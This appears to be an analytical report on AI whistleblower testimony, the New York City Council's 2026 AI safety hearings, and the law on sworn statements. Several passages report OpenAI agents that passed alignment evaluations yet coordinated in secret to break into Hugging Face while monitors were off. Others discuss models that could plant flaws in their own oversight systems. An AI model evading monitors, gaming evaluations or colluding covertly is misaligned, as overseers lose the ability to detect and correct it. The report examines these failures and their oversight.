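They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" but noted OpenAI's explanation that it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. "Apparent" was a sensible word, since their own first questions were about what the researchers had done.

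In the most serious passage, the lawmakers wrote that two other employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI had mentioned none of this in its reply of 31 August. If the account is right, Congress had received many technical reports about what the agents did, but nothing showing that staff had warned the company's leaders about a weakness in advance.

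The lawmakers took the account from The New York Times, so it reached Congress second-hand, as the complaints about computing power had in 2024. But part of it is well supported, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its reasoning monitors were off during the evaluations involved. On the day of Casar's letter, OpenAI also said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were worried about the right thing, although an attack is easier to catch when you already know it happened.

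The executives' alleged answer has not been confirmed in this way, but it closely matches Saunders's Senate testimony. He said OpenAI fitted safety work around its release dates, but gave no example. Emails or meeting notes from the months before the breach could provide one, or show that the executives said something else.

OpenAI's silence about the warnings does not prove that it misled Casar. None of the unanswered questions he listed on 2 September were about warnings from staff, and a company replying to a letter from Congress does not have to volunteer embarrassing facts. A more specific question would have been harder to avoid, but the lawmakers could ask it only after employees' accounts had reached the press.

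It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the October letter by 13 November. Casar and his co-signers were in the minority and could not force it to reply. In January, Democrats will take control of the committees in both chambers, including their subpoena power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's prediction that "they are going to need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee on AI because they want to keep the subject in their own committees. Whichever committee takes it up could demand the two employees' warnings, the executives' replies and OpenAI's records of why it fired the three researchers.

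## Testimony to the New York City Council, October 2026

On 5 October 2026, five days after the Senate hearing that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at City Hall. At the same hearing, it heard from three former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company had sent anyone to respond when four former insiders testified to the Senate in 2024.

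### How a city got the companies to come

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had taught a course at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead", about what cities should do when the federal government is deregulating or failing to act. She told Fortune that AI was "perhaps one of the greatest cases of that", and that New York regulated barber shops and nail salons while AI had very little regulation, as Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. She also had a more immediate reason to act, because AI agents had recently broken into the systems of several organisations, including federal agencies, according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

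Menin wrote to the heads of five companies between 15 and 17 September. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, describes what followed. Meta agreed to take part, but Google and Anthropic had declined by the council's deadline of Friday 25 September. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the other four companies, and the council planned to start serving them at nine on Monday morning. OpenAI and Google accepted on Sunday, and Anthropic accepted late that night. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and the maker of the Grok chatbot, did not answer, so Menin subpoenaed it on Monday.

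If someone ignores a council subpoena, the council can ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court, to enforce it. Menin had often talked about strengthening the council's oversight but issued no subpoenas in her first eight months as speaker (Tissera, 2026, *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?*). Her first subpoena went to SpaceXAI, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026).

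The threat worked on Google and Anthropic, which had already refused. Representative Casar could not make such a threat when he wrote to OpenAI that summer.

Menin had invited the chief executives, but none came. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, Google sent the policy executive Alice Friend, and Meta sent the policy executive Shane Cahill. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Of the four, Graham was probably the best placed to answer technical questions.

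The council met as a Committee of the Whole, which includes all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. Menin chaired the hearing with Carmen De La Rosa, who heads the technology committee. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a collection from the civic technology group BetaNYC. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city called it the first hearing of its kind in the nation and the world. That is a stretch, because the Senate had already held two hearings with former insiders.

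### The bills under review

Menin published ten bills on 25 September, and the council reviewed them at the hearing. Their main proposals were to:

- ban companies from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party has validated it and a person can shut it down with a "kill switch";
- give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies;
- let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards allow someone to jailbreak its system and harm them;
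- make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours;
- make city agencies report how AI affects their workforce;
- give consumers more information about how safe AI models are;
- prohibit deceptive deepfakes.

The first of these is the most ambitious. Neither SB 53 nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a model to pass an outside test before release.

### The three former employees

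Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, testified voluntarily and in person at Menin's request. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely and under subpoena, according to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026).

The council does not seem to have explained why it subpoenaed the two men, who were probably willing to testify. Turner had confirmed that he planned to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, and Kokotajlo had testified to a Senate subcommittee the week before. A subpoena can help a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because he can tell his former employer that the law required him to answer. That may be why the council issued the subpoenas,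 but this is a guess.

The four companies had agreed in advance to testify under oath. It is less clear whether the three former employees also took an oath, so their statements cannot be assumed to be sworn testimony like that of Saunders and Toner in 2024.

### Coxon on code that people barely check

Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". According to Gioino (2026), *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, he considered this the biggest risk in the companies' push to automate their own work. He also said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was working to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it.

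Software companies normally have a second engineer read a code change before it goes into use. If AI writes most of the changes and people only skim them, mistakes can reach the systems that train and monitor the next model. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could also plant flaws in those systems on purpose.

Coxon's account of his own work is a first-hand claim that his former managers could confirm. So is his claim about checking code, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked. He could not have seen how Google or Meta reviews code, and he worked only on pretraining, so other teams at OpenAI and Anthropic may have been more careful. He gave no figures, but companies generally keep records of who approved each change and when, and an auditor could use them to find out how many changes nobody had read properly. The council could have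 asked Anthropic for those figures that same day.

Coxon's best-known statement was his judgement that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction". He put the chance of losing control above 50 per cent but gave no figure for extinction. His forecast was conditional on companies continuing without transparency and safeguards. He also said that AI could do a great deal of good.

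Coxon blamed a startup mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later. He said this was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for "the most powerful technology ever built". His claim about code is more useful than this general complaint, which is a matter of opinion, because it is a specific example of the haste he meant.

### Kokotajlo on noticing misaligned models

Kokotajlo argued that the companies might not know when their safety work had failed. He said their ability to notice misaligned models was "already quite poor" and would soon get much worse. Developers train or "grow" AI systems instead of designing them, he said, which makes the field "more like psychology than engineering". Since the companies were also in a hurry, he argued, they were unusually likely to think they had solved the problem when they had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later".

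He cited the break-in at Hugging Face that summer as evidence. He said that OpenAI's agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", the tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour, but "formed a swarm and coordinated in secret". He added that OpenAI took days to find out.

Kokotajlo was interpreting public evidence, as an outside expert could have done, rather than giving a first-hand account. OpenAI's records could confirm the scores and the delay, but his view that detection will get much worse is a forecast.

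The example is a good one, but it involves two separate failures. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off during the evaluations, which probably contributed to the delay, but a company can fix that by turning them on. The reassuring scores are more worrying, because they suggest a company could run its tests properly and still miss the danger. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach early, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast.

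Kokotajlo also rejected the argument that American companies have to keep going because China will. According to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*, he said that Americans should stop their own companies from endangering them, whether or not China might later do the same. His time at OpenAI gave him no special authority on that question, which is about foreign policy and how much risk a country should accept.

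### Turner on Google's Pentagon deal

Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon. He told the council that the deal came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", and that he had tried to stop it. He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page document of contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the document to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. According to Turner, they never finished evaluating it, and "Google signed while they waited".

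This account was the easiest of the three to check. Turner named the people involved and described a document that Google should still have. The emails would show when he sent it and who received it. Dafoe and Larter could say how far they had got, which Turner may have known only secondhand. The contract would show whether it restricted autonomous weapons or surveillance.

If Turner's account is entirely correct, Google signed an important contract before its own executives had finished considering a safety researcher's objections. That would reflect badly on how the company handled dissent, but it wouldn't show that Google broke a promise, because Turner did not say that Hassabis had agreed to wait. Other people at Google may also have been considering the same issues. The council was an odd place to pursue this, because New York has no say over Pentagon contracts. A congressional committee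 could ask both Google and the Defense Department for the contract's text.

Turner said he had "felt ashamed of Demis and of working at Google". He also criticised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded oversight body. That criticism is a judgement about policy, and his estimate of "roughly one in three" for the chance of an AI takeover is also a judgement. Coxon's figure was above one half, and Kokotajlo's in 2024 was 70 per cent. The three men were not all forecasting the same event, but the spread suggests that people do not learn the true probability by working at a frontier developer.

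### What the companies answered

Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", but none could. Cahill, for Meta, said he did not have the precise framework in front of him, and Menin called it "troubling at best" that he could not quantify the risk.

ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Dwyer, answering for OpenAI, did not know the figure. Dwyer did not think it mattered whether it was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", and added that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that they could keep them under human control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

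She was too hard on Dwyer. The former employees' figures weren't based on measurements, and a figure from OpenAI would have been no better. Dwyer gave her something more useful, a standard the council could hold the company to. It resembles the promise OpenAI made in Seoul in 2024, but an "extremely strong case" implies that somebody has to make the argument, presumably in writing, and officials can ask to read it.

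OpenAI had either made no such case for the models that broke into Hugging Face, and so had not met the standard Dwyer was describing, or had made one that was wrong. It had also recently fired Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases, which are this kind of argument.

Otherwise the representatives spoke mostly in general terms. They said their systems were already improving people's lives, and the Associated Press paraphrased them as saying they were "laser-focused on safety". They were open to some of the council's proposals. Dwyer told Menin, "I share your commitment to ensuring that technology is developed safely".

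The table compares the former employees' main claims with the companies' answers. Reporters quoted only a small part of the ten-hour hearing, so they may have left out a company's answers to some of these claims.

| Claim | Kind | What the companies answered that day |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI (Coxon) | Judgement | No company gave a figure; OpenAI agreed that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable |
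| The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three (Turner) | Judgement | The same |
| The companies move fast and fix things later (Coxon and Kokotajlo) | Judgement, based partly on experience | Disagreement in general terms: all four stressed their focus on safety |
| AI writes most of the code, and people no longer check it carefully (Coxon) | First-hand for OpenAI and Anthropic | No answer reported |
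| Coxon was working to automate his own job at Anthropic | First-hand | No answer reported |
| The companies are bad at noticing misaligned models (Kokotajlo) | Judgement, based on public evidence | No direct answer reported; Dwyer's standard assumes that a company can show it is in control |
| OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done (Kokotajlo) | Not first-hand, but checkable from records | No answer reported; OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself |
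| Google signed the Pentagon deal before executives had finished reviewing Turner's terms | First-hand in part | No answer reported |

The companies and their critics agreed most on the largest question, whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed that AI development needed to slow down, so a company representative could accept the testimony about catastrophe without contradicting their chief executive. The claims about code review and the Pentagon deal were much less dramatic, but they were about particular companies, which could have confirmed or denied them from their own records.

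### SpaceXAI's missed hearing and its return

SpaceXAI did not appear on 5 October. Menin called its absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the council announced on 13 October that the company had agreed to testify. The technology committee held the hearing on 16 October.

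The subpoena called for Musk or another representative, and SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs. She testified under oath, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

The committee also heard from Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok. He said that only three of its 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there. First-hand claims with numbers are rare in this kind of testimony, and staff lists could show whether this one was right. The result would depend partly on which employees count as safety staff, since those who filter harmful requests or investigate complaints may do safety work without training models. Even so, a company that disagreed with Kim could easily have given the committee its own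 figure.

Castillo Madrid said she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of his allegations. This may well have been true, but it neither confirmed nor denied what he said. The subpoena made SpaceXAI attend, but the company could choose its representative, so the council questioned someone who did not know about the most relevant dispute. De La Rosa complained that the company was ["unable to produce answers to basic questions"] (The Riverdale Press, *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'*, 2026). A subpoena for documents, such as staff lists and the records of Kim's dismissal, would have been harder to satisfy without giving the council answers.

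Menin got better evidence by showing the committee that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into the incident, but did not directly address the images. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, testified about her legal dispute with the company over explicit images and videos that Grok had allegedly made of her without her consent. Menin's demonstration was enough to show that Grok's safeguards could fail. Testimony from Kim, a former employee, was useful because it offered a possible reason, which was that hardly anyone worked on the safeguards.

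### Present harms and the limits of a city's power

Before the first hearing, the Tech Action Working Group of the city's Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) published *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify. The group objected that Menin had called the hearing over claims about extinction in the distant future, when AI was already harming New Yorkers. It pointed to facial recognition, surveillance by police and immigration officers, the effect of data centres on electricity bills, and software that uses personal data to set prices. It also accused her of giving technology companies the spotlight on how to regulate themselves, and called her bills weak.

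The complaint about priorities is partly fair. Bills on deepfakes and on AI's effects on city workers do concern present harms, but the main proposals do not deal with facial recognition, electricity costs or pricing. The word "distant" is unfair to the witnesses, however, because Coxon's warning was about this decade and Kokotajlo's main example was a break-in that had already happened. The council also took public testimony in person, by video and in writing, so people could raise subjects it had left out. By 16 October, Menin and the technology committee were questioning SpaceXAI about sexualised images, a harm as immediate as any on the group's list.

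A second doubt is whether a city can regulate AI developers at all. Federal and state governments make most AI policy, as The Straits Times noted, and the Trump administration has set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Its first target was Colorado, which gutted its law five weeks after the department sued, according to Gioino. New York State also has the RAISE Act, and companies could argue that a city cannot add stricter rules on the same subject.

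Menin, speaking as a regulatory lawyer and former head of the city's consumer protection department, answered that there "absolutely is a leading role for New York City to play". She denied that the bills would stifle innovation, arguing that people would trust AI products more if the city regulated them sensibly. Council member Carl Wilson, who introduced the bill on consumer information, said, "We cannot wait for Washington to act."

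These are good reasons for wanting to act, but they don't show that the city has the power to. City inspectors can visit a nail salon in New York, but AI companies train their models elsewhere and sell them everywhere. A ban on unvalidated systems would therefore affect a national market, and a court might well object to that. The proposals on city contractors and agencies look much safer legally, because the city is setting terms for its own suppliers and offices. Officials could still learn a good deal from a requirement to report incidents within 24 hours if frontier developers want the city's business.

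### What happened to the bills

The council does not appear to have passed any of the ten bills by early December 2026. In October the whistleblower proposal became Introduction 2605, sponsored by Menin, and it was still under consideration after the second hearing. The technology committee said it would follow up with more correspondence, legislative proposals and advocacy.

Menin said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". Introduction 2605 would reward them with part of the fines or penalties the city recovers from AI companies that break the law. Federal securities law already has a similar reward. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's federal bill offers employees a share of fines, so the idea is new among the AI measures that followed the insiders' warnings.

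A reward could matter a great deal to employees at these companies, who may have to risk valuable shares and a well-paid career to speak up. But it would depend on a fine for breaking the law, and many of the dangers that worried the Right to Warn signatories involved no illegal conduct. None of the three men who testified on 5 October would have an obvious claim to a payment. Careless code review, weak tests for misalignment and an unrestricted Pentagon contract may be bad practice, but nobody showed that they were illegal in New York.

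The council could change that by passing its other bills. If companies had to get outside validation before selling a system in the city, an employee who knew that a company had skipped or faked it could report a violation and perhaps collect a share of the fine. The reward would be worth much more if the validation bill also passed.

However, the validation bill has its own problem, which Kokotajlo's testimony illustrates best. If OpenAI's agents could get reasonable scores on alignment tests before they broke into another company, an outside validator using similar tests might have approved them too. Lofgren and Eshoo had raised the same problem with SB 1047. A validator could still check simpler things that mattered in the summer's incidents, such as whether the monitors were on, who had the authority to stop a test, and whether a person had read the code.

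## What testimony adds to a press interview

A former employee of a frontier developer who wants to raise an alarm can give an interview, post on X, write to an official or testify. Most of those who testified between 2024 and 2026 had already done at least one of the other three, so lawmakers often heard claims that had first been made elsewhere. An oath makes lying riskier in principle, but in practice it matters less than it seems to. A hearing also gives officials powers that no reporter has, few of which they have used.

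### When a false statement is a crime

The federal perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, covers anyone who takes an oath and then wilfully states a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". A statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it. An honest mistake is not perjury, so if Saunders overestimated how many people could have stolen GPT-4, he would not have committed perjury as long as he believed his estimate.

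A misleading answer may not be perjury either. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer is not perjury and that it was the lawyer's job to ask again. The ruling protects company witnesses at least as much as their critics. Toner told senators that Altman's description of OpenAI's safety testing could be accurate and still give them very little information, and a prosecutor would have almost no basis for a perjury charge over a description like that.

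Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the federal government about something material, even when not under oath. For statements to Congress, it covers only administrative matters, documents that the law requires people to submit, and any "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. A committee's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. A hearing to gather opinions on a bill might not, and a company's reply to individual members probably doesn't. Neither the five senators who questioned OpenAI in July 2024 nor Casar and his colleagues in 2026 seem to have been acting for a committee. OpenAI's written answers to them therefore carried less legal risk than Saunders's testimony.

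New York's perjury law, Article 210 of the Penal Law, applies to sworn testimony before any body with legal authority to take it, and the City Charter gives council committees that authority. A deliberate lie under oath is a misdemeanour, or a felony if it is material testimony. Prosecutors generally need more than one person's word to prove that the statement was false. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills* that representatives of the four companies testified under oath on 5 October 2026, which exposed them to prosecution if they lied. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner faced the same risk only if the council swore them in too, which is unclear. A subpoena made Turner and Kokotajlo appear, but it did not by itself put them under oath.

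An unsworn letter to a governor usually carries no criminal risk. The same is mostly true of a letter to a state attorney general, although California makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give its attorney general a false report of a crime. The people who asked Bonta and Jennings to stop OpenAI's restructuring relied on charity law and did not report a crime. Writing to a federal agency carries more risk, because section 1001 covers the executive branch without the limits that apply to Congress. The insiders who complained to the SEC in 2024 therefore took a bigger legal risk than Saunders and Kokotajlo when they wrote to Newsom that August.

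| Form of statement | Maximum prison term for a knowing, material lie |
|---|---|
| Interview, post or essay | None |
| Letter to a governor or state legislators | Usually none |
| Letter to a state attorney general | Usually none, unless it falsely reports a crime |
| Complaint to a federal agency such as the SEC | Five years |
| Unsworn statement to a congressional committee | Five years, but only in an investigation or review |
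| Sworn testimony to Congress | Five years |
| Sworn testimony to the New York City Council | Seven years |

All of these laws are hard to apply to forecasts. Coxon was giving an opinion when he told the council that he thought humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI. Even if humanity never loses control, that would not prove he lied, because the loss may still have been likely. Prosecutors would have to show that he didn't believe what he said, perhaps with a private message in which he put the chance at 1 per cent. An oath therefore adds almost no credibility to the probabilities that make headlines, but it adds more to claims about who received a document and when.

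Even for claims of that kind, prosecutions are rare. In a 2007 law review article, *The Perjury Paradox*, P. J. Meitl counted only six people convicted of perjury or related offences for lying to Congress since the 1940s. A few cases have followed. In 2012, a jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens of lying to a House committee about steroids. In 2018, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty to lying in a written statement to two committees about when work on a property project in Moscow had stopped. Prosecutors need evidence like the records in Cohen's case, which showed the real dates. Congress cannot prosecute, so a committee that suspects a lie has to persuade the Justice Department to do so.

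### Protection from lawsuits and intimidation

A former employee may worry less about prison than about being sued by one of the richest companies in the world. If a company sues over something they said in an interview, they have to rely on the ordinary defences to defamation, such as truth or opinion.

A legislative witness has much stronger protection. Under the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a witness has an "absolute" privilege for testimony that has some relation to the proceeding. The company would lose its defamation suit even if it could prove that the witness had lied. Only a prosecutor could punish the lie, and prosecutors hardly ever do. A former employee who wanted to invent a story might therefore face less practical risk telling it to a Senate committee under oath than telling it to a newspaper.

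The privilege does not cover an interview in the corridor after the testimony, and the law is less settled for witnesses before local bodies such as a city council. Because the privilege is a defence to defamation, it may not help a witness whose former employer sues over a confidentiality agreement. Toner told senators that confidentiality obligations limited what she could say about Altman and the board.

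Letters also get some protection, depending on the state. Section 47 of California's Civil Code protects statements made in legislative and other official proceedings, and the state's courts have applied it to people who ask officials to investigate. It probably covers what the former OpenAI employees sent to Bonta. Its protection is less certain for the same text on a public website, and most of these letters were written for the public as well as the official addressed.

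Testimony also makes it safer for newspapers to repeat an accusation. Section 74 of New York's Civil Rights Law bars lawsuits over a "fair and true report" of a legislative proceeding. An editor might hesitate to print Devin Kim's claim that SpaceXAI fired him for raising safety concerns, but could safely report that he made the claim in testimony to the council.

Two other federal statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1505 and 1512, make it a crime to use threats or corrupt pressure to obstruct a congressional inquiry or influence a witness. They might deter a company from pressuring a witness before a hearing. But they give a dismissed employee no way to get the job back, which is why insiders have also asked for whistleblower laws.

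### Three claims before and after testimony

The table compares what Saunders, Turner and Coxon said in their testimony with what each had already said in public. For the two who spoke in New York, it relies on published accounts of a very long hearing, which may have left out some of the points they seem to have dropped.

| Claim | What the testimony added | New documents | What the witness left out or softened |
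|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders on security at OpenAI | That he and hundreds of others could have stolen GPT-4 | None | Altman's assurances to the Senate; Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal |
| Turner on Google's Pentagon deal | The names of two executives; an estimate of the risk of an AI takeover | None reported | The contract's non-binding limits; possible innocent reasons for the delay |
| Coxon on losing control of AI | Details about unchecked code and the automation of his own job; odds of more than one in two | None reported | The deadline of "the end of the decade"; executives' private fears |

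### Saunders

In July 2024 Saunders told the *Big Technology* podcast that he had resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". Coverage of the interview was mostly about OpenAI putting new products ahead of safety. He addressed security more directly in an August letter on SB 1047, written with Kokotajlo, but for that part they relied on newspaper reports of a hacker's break-in and on Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal.

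His claim in September that he could have stolen GPT-4 himself seems to have been new, and he knew it firsthand. Of the three, this is the clearest case of a legislature hearing an important fact before the press did. But the claim was in his prepared statement, so he didn't make it because he was under oath or because a senator asked. He could have told a reporter instead, and a good reporter would also have asked OpenAI for a response.

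The spoken and written versions also differ slightly. Saunders wrote of hundreds of other engineers, but in Hendrix's transcript he says "hundreds of other employees". The weakness would be worse if it had extended beyond the engineers, many of whom needed access to the models for their work. Nobody asked him about the difference, though he probably meant the same people both times.

More surprisingly, Saunders's opening statement left out a contrast he had drawn in August between OpenAI's security and what Altman told senators in May 2023 about its strict internal controls. Speaking to the same subcommittee in September, Saunders said only that OpenAI claimed to take security seriously. The senators could have compared the two men's statements, since both had spoken to them.

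### Turner

The main facts about Google's contract with the Pentagon came out through the press. The Information reported it first, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, which also quotes the clause that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to Fortune (2026), Turner then wrote on X, while still working at Google DeepMind, that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He also wrote that Google had accepted it could not veto how the military used its models.

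Turner gave a full account that July in an essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He sent his proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and got no answer. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior staff, who seemed excited but warned that he would not hear back for months. He went back to the two executives, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted all its AI suppliers to accept such terms by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply. The press reported the deal on 27 April.

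Turner did not name the two executives in the essay, but he identified them to the council as Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Anyone investigating the matter now knows whom to ask. The subpoena may have made him more willing to name them, though he had already been prepared to criticise more famous people by name.

In most other respects the essay is better evidence. Turner told the council that "Google signed while they waited", which suggests that the executives did not act on an objection until it was too late. The essay's dates show that they had less than four weeks to assess 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. In the essay, Turner acknowledged that he did not know what had happened and that there might have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". He agreed the Pentagon would have refused his terms, though he thought Google could then have walked away.

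He was also more exact about the contract in the essay. He told the council that the contract had no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. In July he had explained that it contained some non-binding "should not" language. This supports his basic complaint, but a council member who heard only the shorter version would not know that Google had asked for anything. The essay also mentions that an ethics review had apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, which is in the company's favour.

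He seems to have been gentler on one point in October. Stan paraphrases him as saying that policy staff were still reviewing his proposal when Google signed. In the essay, he wrote that the two executives had left his messages unanswered and never evaluated the proposal. A committee would need the messages themselves to determine which account is closer to the truth.

In an introductory note to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner told readers that they could not verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly". Appearing before the council and naming Dafoe and Larter did not make those descriptions verifiable. He published a general version of his proposal on his website, so anyone can judge the terms he wanted, but like the note, it came with the essay and not with the testimony.

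### Coxon

In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". This claim is easier to investigate than his forecast because it is first-hand and colleagues could confirm or deny it. At the council hearing, representatives of both his former employers were under oath and could have told members whether they had heard their own bosses express fear privately, but no published account suggests that anyone asked them.

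Coxon's interviews that week made the warning more vivid without adding much evidence. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that AI development didn't look very different from "Terminator" or other science fiction films. By contrast, what he told the council about code and about automating his own work gave some substance to the claim in his thread that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence".

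Testimony therefore helped more in his case than in Turner's. But the most useful fact about Coxon's own credibility came from a reporter. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up shares so soon before receiving them makes it less likely that his warnings were advertising, as people often suspect of warnings about all-powerful AI, although he could still be wrong about the danger.

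### Questions, records and documents

Reporters can ask follow-up questions as well as senators can, but they cannot make a company appear. In New York, company representatives appeared at the same hearing as their critics and had to respond to officials in public. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked them which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against and why, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The question was clever because a company that says it welcomes regulation can hardly avoid it with another general statement of support.

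Even with everyone in one place, the council got few straight answers. The companies gave few firm commitments, and a day later the council was still waiting for written answers, Rijo reported. Anthropic shows how guarded a company witness can be. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, had replied to Coxon's thread, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

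Four weeks later, Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst case, and Logan Graham gave no figure for Anthropic. The Associated Press quoted him as telling the council that getting AI wrong "has real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust". Hubinger was writing for himself and Graham was representing his employer, so their statements could be expected to differ. Still, the public learned more about opinion inside Anthropic from Hubinger's voluntary post than from Graham's sworn testimony. A council member could have read Hubinger's estimate aloud and asked Graham whether he agreed.

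The public record is a more dependable benefit. Blumenthal had the 2024 witnesses' full written statements added to the Senate's record, so anyone can compare them with later events. BetaNYC published a transcript of the council hearing with a timestamp for each of its 830 turns of speech, along with 45 official documents. Statements posted elsewhere online are easier to lose. Turner described trying to hold the AI researcher Stuart Russell to remarks from a February 2026 conference, and noted that the organisers had not put the recording back online after moving their videos, though Turner had kept his own.

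A hearing record becomes valuable when someone uses it, as when Hawley read Altman's 2023 testimony to Toner, and when opponents of OpenAI's restructuring quoted what Altman had told the Senate about nonprofit control. However, the author of an online essay can correct it, whereas most readers of a hearing transcript will never see a correction. Turner, for example, had criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for staying at the company despite a pledge not to support autonomous weapons. When Dean left in August, Turner added a note saying so.

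The greatest potential advantage of a hearing is the power to demand documents, which reporters lack. Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime under 2 U.S.C. 192, with a jail term of one to twelve months, and the City Charter lets council committees demand documents as well as witnesses. But there is no public sign that anyone used this power to test what Saunders, Turner or Coxon had said. Officials would have learned more from OpenAI's access logs from before February 2024, from Turner's messages to the two executives, or from Anthropic's code review records than from another hour of speeches.

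### Short rounds, friendly witnesses and no cross-examination

Each senator had five minutes at the 2024 hearing. That is enough time to get a quotation, but rarely enough to establish what a witness saw, when they saw it and how they know. Senators also share the hearing with colleagues who want to ask about other subjects. A reporter can interview someone for an hour on a single subject and call the next day with more questions.

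The people who call the witnesses often have a bill to promote. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework before they invited Saunders and Toner. Menin wrote the council's most ambitious proposal, asked Coxon to testify and chaired the hearing, where she said that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason", according to Rijo. This doesn't make the witnesses dishonest, but it means that officials are unlikely to have invited a former employee who thought OpenAI's safety work was good, such as Sutskever, who said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely.

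Senate rules let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if enough of its members ask. This helps bring in opposing views when the parties disagree about a bill. But in 2024 the committee's senior Democrat and senior Republican wanted much the same law, so a company or a sceptical researcher had no one on the committee to argue their side.

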